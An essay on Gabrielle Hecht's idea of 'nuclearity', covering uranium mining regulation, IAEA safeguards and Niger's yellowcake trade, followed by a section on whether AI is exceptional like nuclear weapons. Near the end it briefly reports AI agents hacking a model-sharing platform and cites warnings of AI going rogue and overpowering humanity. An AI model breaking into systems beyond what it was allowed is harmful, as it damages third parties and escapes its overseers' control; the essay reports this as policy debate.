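# Gabrielle Hecht's "nuclearity" and the politics of AI exceptionalism

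## What Hecht means by "nuclearity"

Nuclearity is the status of counting as nuclear. The historian of technology Gabrielle Hecht developed the idea in articles from 2003 onwards and then in the book *Being Nuclear* (2012), where she asks what makes a state, an object, an industry or a workplace "nuclear". She argues that the answer depends on institutions, instruments and interested parties, not on radioactivity alone, and that it affects inspections, the price of uranium and the health of miners. Similar questions have since come up about whether artificial intelligence is exceptional in the way nuclear weapons are, and which software the law should treat as AI.

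Hecht studied physics at MIT before earning a doctorate in the history and sociology of science, and is now emeritus faculty at Stanford, according to the university's profile, *Gabrielle Hecht*. The book draws on more than a decade of interviews and research in company and state archives in Africa, Europe and North America.

The US government treated uranium from Niger as nuclear when it accused Iraq of trying to buy it, but not when Niger produced it. In January 2003 President George W. Bush declared in the State of the Union address that Saddam Hussein had recently sought uranium from Africa. Bush's officials insisted that Iraq had tried to buy 500 tons of yellowcake, the concentrate that mills make from uranium ore, from Niger, and they offered this as evidence of an Iraqi bomb programme. The papers behind the claim were forgeries. Hecht recounts in *An elemental force* (2012) that experts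 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, proved this within hours of seeing them. In 1995 the US Office of Technology Assessment had published a report on proliferation with a table of countries and their "nuclear activities". It recorded none for Niger, Gabon or Namibia, although those three countries supplied more than a fifth of the uranium that fuelled power plants in Europe, the United States and Japan that year.

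The contrast is a little less stark than it sounds. The table's compilers wrote "Yes" beside any state that had a power or research reactor running or under construction, or that held fissile material. (Iraq got a "Yes", with a footnote that its reactors no longer worked.) They were recording what states already had, whereas Bush was talking about what one state meant to do, so the two don't contradict each other. But their rule is the kind of thing that interests Hecht, because somebody had decided that a small research reactor counts and a uranium mine does not.

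### The vocabulary

Since 1945, both supporters and opponents of the bomb have believed that nuclear things differ in essence from all other things. Hecht calls this belief nuclear exceptionalism, the "insistence on an essential nuclear difference". It suited both camps, since nuclear scientists and engineers enjoyed more prestige, power and money than their "conventional" colleagues, and anti-nuclear groups could point to unprecedented dangers.

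Hecht had argued earlier, in *Africa and the Nuclear World* (2009), that exceptionalism also shaped institutions and equipment, not only language. Governments created atomic energy agencies with separate funding and lines of accountability. A new discipline, health physics, developed to deal with radiation separately from all other workplace hazards. It had its own instruments, such as dosimeters, which measure radiation in people, and Geiger counters, which measure it in places. A site gets all of this once officials treat it as nuclear, but otherwise its workers may never be given dosimeters.

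Banalization is the opposite claim, that the thing in question is ordinary and needs no special treatment. Hecht regards both claims as moves in an argument. She calls the subject of the argument technopolitical, meaning that technical and political work produce the result together. In the 2009 article, she writes, "Politics shape its technologies, but its technologies also shape its politics."

Before the 1980s, the film badges and pens that miners wore registered gamma rays from the surrounding rock but not alpha radiation from the radon decay products they breathed in. A company could therefore give every miner a badge and still have no record of the dose to his lungs, and a sick miner would have no measurement to show a doctor or a court. Hecht describes such arrangements with a term from Michelle Murphy's work on sick building syndrome, "regimes of perceptibility", which refers to the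 instruments, rules and experts that make some hazards visible and leave others unseen.

In the 2012 article, Hecht describes nuclearity as "a contested technopolitical category" and as "a property distributed among things" more than an essential property of any one of them. It also comes in degrees. In *Nuclear impacts*, a response to that article, Macfarlane (2012) describes it as the question of whether, and by how much, something is nuclear.

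### The argument

Nobody doubts that bombs and reactors are nuclear, even when people bitterly dispute their legitimacy. Uranium mines are harder to classify, and Hecht writes that they are "not born nuclear". Mills turn the ore into yellowcake, and other plants convert that into a gas, enrich it and make it into fuel for bombs. The material becomes nuclear somewhere in this process, but physics does not determine where.

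Her first premise is that radiation exists whether or not anyone measures it or makes a political issue of it. Uranium decays into radon, which decays into further elements called its "daughters", and these give off alpha particles inside the lungs of anyone who inhales them. Studies from the early twentieth century found a high incidence of lung cancer among Czech radium and uranium miners, well before anyone discovered fission and before there was a nuclear industry.

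The presence of radiation, however, "does not suffice" to make a workplace nuclear. People absorb radiation when they eat bananas or fly over the North Pole, as the nuclear industry likes to point out, and no agency supervises them. Hecht explains that the radiation has to be human-made for a workplace to come under the agencies that monitor and limit exposure. Mine operators sometimes argued that radiation from underground rock was natural, while advocates of occupational health maintained that it was human-made. Both had a point, because the rock was radioactive before anyone dug, but the mine put people next to it in a closed tunnel. A Geiger counter could not settle the dispute, since its reading would be the same either way.

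The size of the dose did not decide who counted as a nuclear worker either. In 1963 Duncan Holaday of the US Public Health Service told a conference in Vienna that uranium miners received more internal radiation than any other workers in the nuclear energy industry, yet the US Atomic Energy Commission did not officially accept that they were nuclear workers.

The third premise is that the status takes scientific, legal and political work. Hecht's best evidence is a comparison between the United States and France, whose miners were both exposed to radon. The American commission was the only legal buyer of uranium ore in the country and paid prospectors rewards for finding it. When its own scientists began to worry about radon, it insisted that mines were the responsibility of ordinary state and federal agencies and fell outside the special provisions of the Atomic Energy Act. Those agencies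 lacked the expertise or the authority to enforce a limit. Public Health Service scientists could take readings only if mine operators let them in, and only after agreeing not to tell the miners why. A national exposure standard passed in 1967 but took several more years to become enforceable. In 1990 the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act made miners from the early Cold War eligible for payments if they could prove a radiation-related illness. In Hecht's judgement, American uranium mining became uncontestedly nuclear work only then.

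The French atomic energy commission took the opposite view from the start. It monitored its mines with the same laboratories and equipment it used for reactors, gave miners dosimeters, and gave its radiation experts authority over mine superintendents, at least in principle. By 1962 it had collected 35,000 radon samples, while the US Public Health Service had collected 6,000.

This is good evidence that the status varied while the hazard stayed much the same, but weaker evidence that the status protected anyone. In 1958 the French radiation division announced that there had been no cases of over-exposure, but former miners later told interviewers about early shafts with hardly any ventilation, where their dosimeter needles shot off the scale. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Nuclear Others* (2012), a review of the book, that French uranium miners got cancer too. The classification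 did give them a basis for demands. By the early 1960s French miners had their own account of what made their work nuclear, and they used it in bargaining.

The French practice was not reproduced well in the colonies, including Gabon, and in some places hardly anyone had done the work needed for a mine to count as nuclear. In Madagascar, Hecht met former miners who had never heard of nuclear weapons, and one of them asked her why foreigners wanted the ore.

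If it takes work to make something count as nuclear, other work can undo that status. In 1957, uranium production counted as nuclear enough to win South Africa a seat on the IAEA's board, but by 1968 the agency's inspection rules excluded uranium mines.

The last premise is that people fight over the label because of the inspections, better prices, workplace protection and prestige that come with it. Hardly anyone, then, is for or against nuclearity as such. Niger's government wanted its uranium to be exceptional when it was bargaining over the price, while producers who hoped for a free market wanted it to be banal. The American commission took both positions at once. It treated ore as so exceptional that no one else could buy it, but treated the air in the mines as someone else's responsibility.

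Macfarlane extends the point to radioactive waste, where the label frightens some communities and attracts others. Nevada resisted after Congress decided in 1987 to examine a site there for a repository. Sweden and Finland succeeded in finding sites partly by choosing towns that already had nuclear facilities and did not mind more. Carlsbad, New Mexico, an area of potash mining and oil and gas exploration, had no nuclear past but volunteered in the 1970s because its potash industry was failing. It now has a repository for plutonium-contaminated waste from the weapons complex and would like high-level waste as well.

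### Does the argument deny physical danger?

Calling a category contested can sound like claiming that the danger is imaginary. Macfarlane, a sympathetic reader, calls nuclear status a "social construct" that does not depend on the thing itself. Publishers Weekly's hostile review, *Being Nuclear* (2012), describes nuclearity as a "fickle" concept, in effect a rhetorical strategy, and calls the book "sketchy and occasionally misleading" on the health risks of radiation.

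Hecht had answered the general charge three years earlier. She wrote that "materiality matters tremendously", that enough atomic explosions can destroy the planet, and that "radiation exposure really can cause cancer". Her argument depends on these physical effects, because if radon were harmless, the American miners would have lost nothing by having their work classed as ordinary mining. Macfarlane's gloss is too strong for the same reason. Hecht calls nuclearity "technopolitical", and the technical part includes alpha particles.

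Hecht also writes that the question "does radon cause cancer?" has "no single, abstract answer" apart from the politics of experts, labour, capitalism and colonial history. Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with the sentence about cancer. Her reasons are mostly about proof. To show that radon caused an illness, researchers have to separate its effects from those of everything else in a mine's air. They also have to decide what counts as an effect. Labour lawyers and mining companies disagree, for example, about whether to count lung cancer thirty years after a man's last shift. Researchers also need to know the dose. The instruments that could catch radon daughters were heavy and stood at fixed points, and managers averaged the readings, which hid the "hot spots" far from the air intakes. In South African mines, white foremen stationed black workers in such places.

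Hecht's evidence supports a claim about who can demonstrate harm, to whom, and with what records, which is enough for her purposes. It does not bear on whether alpha particles damage lungs, and Wellerstein, who largely approves of the book, says without qualification that inhaled radon daughters significantly increase lung cancer among miners. Hecht's critics can fairly point to a gap in the evidence. Companies that did not measure exposure left historians little to count, and South Africa destroyed records at the end of apartheid, so the book can more easily show how the hazard stayed hidden than how many people it killed.

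### Is it only a new word?

Wellerstein objects instead that nuclearity is "a new piece of jargon" for something scholars of nuclear history already knew well. Since the early 1970s, people have argued over whether a reactor is an exceptionally dangerous way to make electricity or "essentially a giant tea-kettle". People began arguing over whether the first atomic bombs were special weapons or just an expedient form of firebombing shortly after Hiroshima.

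The complaint is fair as far as the phenomenon goes. The examples also show that the word "nuclearity" is ambiguous. In the tea-kettle dispute, everyone agrees that a reactor is nuclear, but they disagree about whether that calls for special treatment. With a mine, the parties disagree about whether it counts as nuclear at all. Hecht tends to treat the two questions as one, as when she writes of rendering something "nuclear and therefore exceptional". They are often linked, because the usual reason for keeping a mine out of the category is to avoid applying the special rules to it. But one can accept that a thing belongs to a class and still deny that the class needs its own rules.

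Wellerstein nonetheless thinks the word is useful, because it draws attention to the fact that people made the category in a field that slides easily into technological determinism, the belief that a technology dictates its own social consequences. Wellerstein also thinks Hecht is right to stress how much equipment and organization it takes even to be aware of a nuclear hazard. A negligent regulator can keep radon invisible just by telling workers nothing, issuing no badges, taking no air samples, and keeping any data secret, while making it visible is expensive and slow. The uranium trade and Africa were also new subjects for this kind of analysis, in a literature that had concentrated heavily on the United States. *Becoming Nuclear* (Hamidi 2025) still treats nuclear status as inherently technopolitical, and argues that because the technology has both civil and military uses, even a technical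 authority like the IAEA has to enter into politics.

Wellerstein concludes that exceptionalism has on average won out over banalization, which has gained ground only under immense political or economic pressure, such as the drive to promote nuclear power. That seems right for bombs and, more debatably, for reactors. But uranium mining was under such pressure almost from the beginning, because governments wanted the ore and companies wanted to sell it, and American miners' work was treated as ordinary until 1990.

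## How uranium gained and lost its nuclear status

### Seats and inspections at the IAEA

In the 1950s South Africa wanted uranium mining to count as a nuclear activity because that would help it get a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The eight governments negotiating the agency's design planned to reserve seats for the countries "most advanced" in atomic energy. Möser (2024) recounts in *Into the Cold War* that South African diplomats got the production of source materials, such as uranium, included in the formula for deciding which countries were most advanced. The apartheid government was too isolated at the United Nations to hope for an elected seat, but the formula gave it a nearly permanent one. Macfarlane notes that the country had uranium mines at the time but no other nuclear facilities.

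Hecht adds that South Africa lobbied hard for a board seat because its contracts with the United States and Britain would soon run out and it wanted influence over any future uranium market. The board also needed a member for "Africa and the Middle East", and during the Suez crisis South Africa seemed more acceptable than Egypt or Israel.

The IAEA's first inspection rules, set out in *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), attached no safeguards to mines, mining equipment or ore-processing plants. Hecht dates the mines' loss of nuclear status to 1968 and connects it with lobbying that uranium producers began in the late 1960s. But the exclusion was at least seven years old by then, so the lobbying could have kept or widened it but could not have created it. The earlier date also strengthens her broader argument, because it shows that by 1961 the same agency was treating uranium production as nuclear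 when it allocated seats but not when it decided what to inspect. South Africa benefited from both decisions.

In 1968 the IAEA extended its safeguards procedures to the plants that convert uranium and make fuel, which come soon after the mill. *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) made a "principal nuclear facility" subject to a design review, regular reports and inspections. The maximum number of routine inspections for a reactor ranged from zero to twelve a year, depending on how much material it handled, and inspectors could enter the largest reactors at any time. The definition of a principal nuclear facility covered reactors, enrichment plants and plants for processing nuclear material, "excepting a mine or ore-processing plant". That exception excluded mills, even though they process uranium ore into yellowcake.

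The IAEA went further in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model agreement for countries joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It excluded ore and ore residue from the term "source material" and exempted material in mining or ore processing from safeguards. Full controls began only once uranium was pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel.

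Yellowcake still faced some oversight. A state that accepted the agreement had to tell the agency the quantity, composition and destination of any uranium it exported to a country without nuclear weapons, even if the uranium was not yet subject to full controls. Importers had to report as well, unless the uranium was for non-nuclear purposes. Inspectors did not check these reports at the mine, but Hecht's statement that yellowcake could now, in principle, change hands without government or international oversight is too strong for these states.

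Hecht attributes the exclusion to commercial interests. Producers wanted to sell uranium like any other commodity, and South Africa no longer needed its mines to qualify as a nuclear nation because in 1965 it had started up a research reactor supplied by an American firm. According to Möser, South African officials also worried that inspectors would leak commercial secrets and damage uranium sales. The country stayed out of the NPT and built an enrichment plant that the agency could not inspect. The plant later produced uranium for South Africa's bombs.

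There was also a sound technical reason for not focusing checks on yellowcake. In the 1972 model, the IAEA asked for checks to concentrate on material that someone could readily make into a weapon, and yellowcake must first be converted and enriched. Hecht need not deny this, because a technopolitical decision can have a sound technical reason and also serve commercial interests. But the technical reason makes it hard to tell how much the lobbying changed.

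Uranium mines later regained a little of their nuclear status. Under the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*, whose parties also include other European states and the IAEA, governments must report the location, operating status and estimated capacity of their uranium mines and mills, but they need not account for the material in detail.

### The price of Niger's uranium

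France used the IAEA's definitions in a dispute with Niger in 1974. The French atomic energy commission had stayed in Niger after independence in 1960 and set up two mining companies there, giving the Nigerien state 25 per cent of one and 32 per cent of the other. Niger's first president, Hamani Diori, followed French nuclear politics closely. According to Hecht, Diori got two successive French presidents to acknowledge in writing that uranium dealings had special significance, then used these acknowledgements to keep the price a matter for diplomats rather than companies.

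When OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, raised the price of crude by 70 per cent in 1973, Diori tried to do the same for uranium with the help of Gabon, France's other main supplier. Niger's representatives argued that uranium "transcended commercialism". They said it had helped make France an exceptional, nuclear country, so France ought to make an exceptional contribution to Niger's development by paying more for it. The French delegation answered that uranium was an ordinary commodity and that only the market could determine its value.

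Gabon also wanted a better price but started from the opposite premise. In Wellerstein's summary, President Omar Bongo argued that uranium was banal, so its producers should set the price, as oil producers now did. France agreed that uranium was ordinary but not that producers should set its price. Both governments could therefore use the same classification to support their positions, and it did not settle what uranium was worth.

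A military coup removed Diori in April 1974 and interrupted the talks. The new president, Seyni Kountché, negotiated Niger's right to sell part of the yellowcake to customers of its own choosing, in proportion to its stake in the companies. In 1981 Kountché declared that Niger needed money so badly that it would sell uranium to the devil, meaning Muammar Qaddafi of Libya.

Hecht reports that most sources name three controversial buyers of Niger's yellowcake between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Iraq bought around 300 tons in 1981, and Libya perhaps as much as 2,700 tons. Pakistan bought around 500 tons in 1979, shipped secretly through Libya, and perhaps more in the mid-1980s. Hecht warns that reliable, accessible sources on these contracts are "scant", and she took the figures from compilations published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the International Institute for Strategic Studies.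 If the figures are roughly right, Iraq had bought yellowcake from Niger two decades before the forged papers about a 500-ton sale.

Hecht argues that treating uranium as ordinary made such sales possible and so endangered the order the NPT was meant to protect. The 1968 rules partly support her argument. Before a state could export material under safeguards, the IAEA had to be satisfied that certain conditions were met, such as continued safeguards in the buyer's country. A secret shipment to Pakistan would have broken that rule if it had covered yellowcake and if Niger had accepted it, since safeguards bound only the states that agreed to them.

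African uranium remained important long after these negotiations. Niger, Gabon and Namibia accounted for over 25 per cent of world uranium production in 1995, according to Hecht's 2009 article. (The lower share in her 2012 article is of uranium used in power plants.) Uranium also came to look more like other commodities. The New York Mercantile Exchange opened the first uranium futures market in May 2007, and a month later the spot price reached $136 a pound, up from $16 in January 2004.

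### Exposure limits in Gabon

In Gabon, people argued over how much radiation a miner could absorb before he counted as over-exposed. The mine at Mounana, which began producing ore in 1961, belonged to COMUF, a joint venture between the French atomic energy commission and Mokta, a mining company with long colonial experience. Its first director, Xavier des Ligneris, had run uranium mines in France and tried to follow French practice. Workers wore film badges that recorded gamma rays, and the company sampled the air for radon.

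Hecht found in the company's reports that average radon concentrations in the stopes, the underground chambers where miners dig out ore, regularly exceeded the maximum permissible level, sometimes by a factor of twelve. Many employees went over their annual exposure limit, some in less than eight months. The company then had to move them to less radioactive work, and managers began to fear running out of skilled men. Film results could take eight weeks to arrive, which made it hard to rotate workers in time. Des Ligneris eventually paid for better ventilation, and radon levels fell between March and May 1968.

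Mokta wanted someone more attentive to the budget and replaced des Ligneris that year with one of its own men, Christian Guizol. When gamma exposures rose again, Guizol blamed the workers for wearing their badges incorrectly and put test dosimeters in the shafts to check. The dosimeter readings matched those from the badges. Radon levels rose too, and 78 workers were over the limit in November 1969 and 56 in December.

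Guizol then changed the limit. He had noticed that the International Labour Organization's 1968 guidelines used a different formula for total exposure that was less strict than the French rules of 1959. He wrote a report that justified roughly tripling the permitted radon level and remarked that the new levels were "more advantageous" to the company. By March 1970, no workers were over the limit.

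The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a miner's radon exposure was twice the old limit. In December he was over-exposed, and the company had to find him another job. After the limit tripled, the same exposure came to two-thirds of what the rules allowed, and he could stay where he was. His lungs received the same dose in both cases. Everyone between one and three times the old limit dropped off the list in this way. (The twelvefold readings were for the air in some stopes, not for any man's yearly total, so they are compatible with a count of zero.)

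The evidence is unusually good because it comes from a company that had no motive to exaggerate its own violations, but it is incomplete. Hecht's articles give the number of over-exposed workers but not the underlying readings for those months, so slightly cleaner air could explain part of the drop. Guizol also didn't invent the new standard. Radiation experts still disagreed in 1974 about how to turn a general annual dose into limits for radon, dust and gamma rays, and nobody could show that the French figure was the true boundary of safety. But Guizol adopted the looser formula after his men had exceeded the stricter one, and he recorded in his own report whom the change helped.

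In 1974 Massan Quadjovie, an official from Gabon's mines department, described COMUF's monitoring, including the new count, to an international audience at a conference in Bordeaux. Quadjovie mentioned the change of limits but not the over-exposures that had prompted it, and Hecht thinks he may not have known about them.

Miners had no way to challenge the figures. Marcel Lekonaguia, a shift boss in charge of blasting, developed a persistent cough that he attributed to the dust. COMUF sent men back fifteen minutes after a blast, although French guidelines required at least thirty. Lekonaguia learned from his badge only whether he had reached a limit, not his actual reading. When the mine doctor refused to give him his medical file, he stopped returning the badges, hoping someone would one day read his diagnosis from them. In some months of the mid-1980s, more than a quarter of the workforce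 did not return theirs.

Former workers organised after the mine closed in 1999. In 2006 French campaigning groups sent a team that interviewed nearly 500 of them, most of whom said they had received no formal training about radiation. Areva, the French company that had inherited the mine, promised a "health observatory" in 2007. In 2011 it agreed to demolish 200 houses that were built with waste from the mine and had very high radon levels. But the doctor examining former workers said that year that she could reach no conclusions, because Gabon had no national cancer registry and she could not tell whether the miners had more cancer than anyone else.

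### Mines in the United States, France and South Africa

The US Atomic Energy Commission avoided arguments about where to set a limit on radon in mines by leaving the matter to other agencies. According to Wellerstein, the commission also cited scientific uncertainty and put off regulation until the country had enough domestic ore to meet what officials saw as its national security needs.

The delay lasted beyond the national standard of 1967. Some operators improved their ventilation voluntarily, but many did not, and dozens of former miners died of lung cancer and other diseases caused by their exposure, according to Hecht. Lawsuits against the federal government failed. The 1990 compensation law offered "compassionate payments" in recognition of the miners' contribution to national security, but miners had to support their claims with medical tests and administrative histories.

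By 1962 France had taken 35,000 radon samples and the United States had taken 6,000, partly because they used different methods. The Americans measured radon's decay products directly, which required expensive and complicated instruments. The French measured radon gas and used a formula to estimate the decay products. Each side doubted the other's approach. The counts are good evidence of how large an organisation France had built around its mines, but not of whose miners breathed cleaner air.

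France did much less in Madagascar, where its atomic energy commission mined a uranium ore from 1953 to 1967. Managers tracked gamma doses just long enough to decide whether to move a worker that month, and did not track radon or dust. Private contractors who sold ore to the commission issued no dosimeters. The ore gave off more than twice as much gamma radiation as pitchblende, a very rich uranium ore. One of the commission's experts helped write a 1976 IAEA safety manual that included readings from the concentrated ore, but the commission's publications on radiation protection left out the exposures of the people who had handled it.

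South Africa's mining industry took up the American argument decades later. The government had won its place at the IAEA as a uranium producer, yet the country's mines produced uranium for more than twenty years with no regulatory oversight. The uranium came from gold mines, and the Chamber of Mines, which represented the owners, denied that their shafts were nuclear installations. A 1971 study by J. K. Basson of the South African Atomic Energy Board found no excess lung cancer from radon, but it covered only white miners, who spent much of their time near the cooler air intakes, where there was less radon. It also relied on estimated radiation levels, since the industry had measured them in only about a tenth of the mines.

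Shaun Guy, a British scientist who joined the board's licensing branch in 1980, collected the industry's old data, partly by illegal means. In 1986 he and his colleagues persuaded the manager of one mine to allow a short, confidential survey, which found radon at two to five times the international limits. The Chamber still insisted that radon was "essentially a health issue and not a nuclear energy issue". It lost in 1999, when a new law gave the country's nuclear regulator authority over radiation in mines, although Hecht calls the regulator's victory "more legal than practical". By then the IAEA had counted South African uranium production as nuclear for forty-two years.

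### Gaps in the records

South Africa's official records were destroyed, so Hecht's account of the mines there draws on papers that Guy kept privately. Wellerstein notes that French nuclear archives are notoriously difficult to use. In Gabon, the company let Hecht read whatever she liked in 1998, but the files were so disordered that she could not find complete records on any topic. She found no sign that Gabonese officials had ever inspected radiation in the mine, but she cautions that this does not prove they never did.

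Other records never existed. Wellerstein suggests that mining companies avoided keeping useful records and measuring radon because either could have exposed them to regulation. In Madagascar, Hecht found no evidence that anyone had added up workers' doses over time, and those totals now appear impossible to reconstruct.

Wellerstein sees a "deep irony" in a book about Africa's place in nuclear history that shows almost everything from the perspective of the colonial powers, because they kept most of the files. Hecht's interviews partly make up for this, but they are better evidence of working conditions than of exposure, because many of the former miners she met had not known they were mining uranium.

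The same gaps affect medical research. In the early 1990s an international group reanalysed the eleven existing studies of radon and lung cancer in underground miners. The studies covered miners in Australia, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, France, Sweden and the United States, but none in Africa.

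## Is AI exceptional in the way nuclear weapons are?

Many people now regard artificial intelligence much as nuclear exceptionalists regard the bomb. AI exceptionalism is the view that AI is so unlike other technologies that it needs its own rules, institutions or exemptions. It conflates three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that AI's capabilities are unprecedented, that its dangers are on the scale of nuclear war, and that existing laws and agencies cannot deal with it.

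### Three separate claims

A technology can do unprecedented things and still be ordinary for policy purposes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal".

AI could be dangerous even without unprecedented abilities. A chatbot that explained how to grow a dangerous virus would only be repeating what trained virologists know, but it could tell anyone who asked.

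People who agree that AI poses a grave danger can still disagree about what rules it calls for. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that AI might "go rogue and overpower humanity" (The Irish Times, 2026). Yet he wanted to start with a law that would mainly make companies disclose more about their safety work, because he thought rules written too early could turn into "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called this approach naive for someone who expected "powerful AI" within a year or two.

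Conversely, someone could want new institutions for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. For example, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that lawmakers are wrong to treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, because the resulting rules overlap and contradict each other.

### The case for the nuclear comparison

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI. Hundreds of AI and policy experts signed a statement that year putting the risk of extinction from AI on a level with nuclear war. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, discusses both as part of a debate full of references to the 1940s. The experts' statement was about priorities and proposed no agency, so someone could sign it and still oppose Altman's idea.

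Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, compared AI to nuclear weapons in the title of a 2025 article for TIME, "The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. A longer strategy by Hendrycks and colleagues adapts the Cold War logic of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower dared attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each power can attack the other's AI infrastructure, so a state that tried to dominate its rivals by reaching superintelligence alone would expect them to disable the project. This expectation should deter it from trying, but only if rivals can tell in time what it is building.

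Bill Gates made the strongest comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in 2026. In 2019 the Microsoft co-founder had grouped AI with nuclear technology as rare technologies that were both promising and dangerous. By September 2026 he thought AI made nuclear weapons look like nothing, according to *Bill Gates med ny advarsel* (Panduro, 2026). *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him calling AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near".

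*比尔·盖茨最新专访* (冷眸, 2026) summarises for Chinese readers an October interview in which Gates gave Vatican News his reasons. He thinks the personal computer and the internet are poor precedents for AI because people have now made an intelligence that can match or exceed their own at many tasks, which he considers closer to an event in evolution. He worries most about cyberattacks and biological attacks in the next few years, and much less about a machine becoming conscious. He also expects AI to do more good than nuclear energy, and he wants governments to require basic safety checks, which he doubts would slow progress much. Such checks are a mild remedy for something worse than nuclear weapons, which no government lets companies sell to the public.

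In June 2026, Amodei called for more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the best analogy for the time being was to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He proposed rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, with independent testers examining the largest models and the government able to block a release. He added that the most powerful systems might "perhaps relatively soon" look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules. On this view, AI is not yet exceptional in the way nuclear weapons are, but could become so.

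### What researchers borrow from nuclear history

Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation for lessons about governing AI. She sorts them by the problem they address: the early development of a transformative technology, security competition between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

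Researchers who study the early nuclear age often discuss the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. One study concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals would treat a similar AI agreement the same way. Security researchers mostly agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons. Many papers discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most stress its limits, since inspectors would find software much harder to track than uranium.

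The work on domestic safety is more optimistic. Reactor operators have to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same. Others look at nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident but limits how much it has to pay. Exceptional status brought the nuclear industry both stricter supervision and some protection from lawsuits, so a proposal to treat AI like nuclear power could mean either.

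Hatz concludes that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook much of the comparison's purpose. Researchers use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from policies that failed, and to make ambitious proposals respectable by pointing out that governments once discussed equally ambitious ones. None of these uses requires AI to closely resemble a bomb. Finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful too.

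This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it is not evidence that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and Hatz does not present it as such. Her search also somewhat favoured the comparison, because she included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. This leaves out people who thought the comparison pointless.

### Is AI the wrong kind of technology?

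Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think the comparison misleads policymakers. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, while nuclear fission's most important use is in weapons. They also argue that nuclear controls work because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and whoever controls those materials can stop others from building one. AI's closest equivalent is advanced chips. A few firms dominate their production, but smugglers have reportedly taken many to China, competitors can catch up, and anyone can copy a trained model. A single crude bomb also transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

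The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) is more hopeful about physical controls, because a large language model, like a nuclear explosion, requires finite physical inputs. Both positions are reasonable, since governments can control chips, though much less than they can control enriched uranium.

Horowitz and Kahn recommend working through existing bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Their argument is strong against an IAEA for AI but weaker against the claim about danger, since a technology with many harmless uses can also have a few catastrophic ones. They concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, in which case having it would matter as much as having the bomb, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks and Schmidt worry about this case, so the disagreement is partly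 over whether anyone will build such a system.

Other critics say that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, replies that people had to negotiate the nuclear line too. She writes that most proliferation crises centred on disagreements over where it lay, and that states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. The IAEA's decision to exclude uranium mines and mills from its inspections fits this account. Röhrlich also thinks it too simple to say that Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, since they took more than a decade to create the agency. Even so, Hiroshima showed what a nuclear bomb does to a city, and nobody has comparable evidence of the worst AI could do.

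Some specialists would keep a nuclear comparison but change it. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), likens AI to nuclear winter, a disruption that spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* urges nuclear experts to help govern AI but calls nuclear weapons "totally unique", so its argument about AI retains the old nuclear exceptionalism.

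### Who gains, and are the capabilities exaggerated?

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, November 2026) describes AI exceptionalism as an "ontological shield" for companies. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" covers many different kinds of systems, and that treating them as one unprecedented thing makes it easier to suspend ordinary legal duties or put off accountability. Their example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They say that talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure look like an unpredictable quirk of the technology.

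They also think catastrophic warnings work as advertising, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful. Strict licensing could then keep smaller competitors out. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, suspected something similar when American AI companies asked for regulation in September 2026, saying in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel* that it would slow down everyone behind them and let them keep first place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that such calls get his company accused of hype and regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

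Such motives are a reason to check the warnings, but not proof that they are false. Exceptional status can also hurt AI companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, citing national security concerns that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls "undefined". According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the company switched the models off for every customer within hours.

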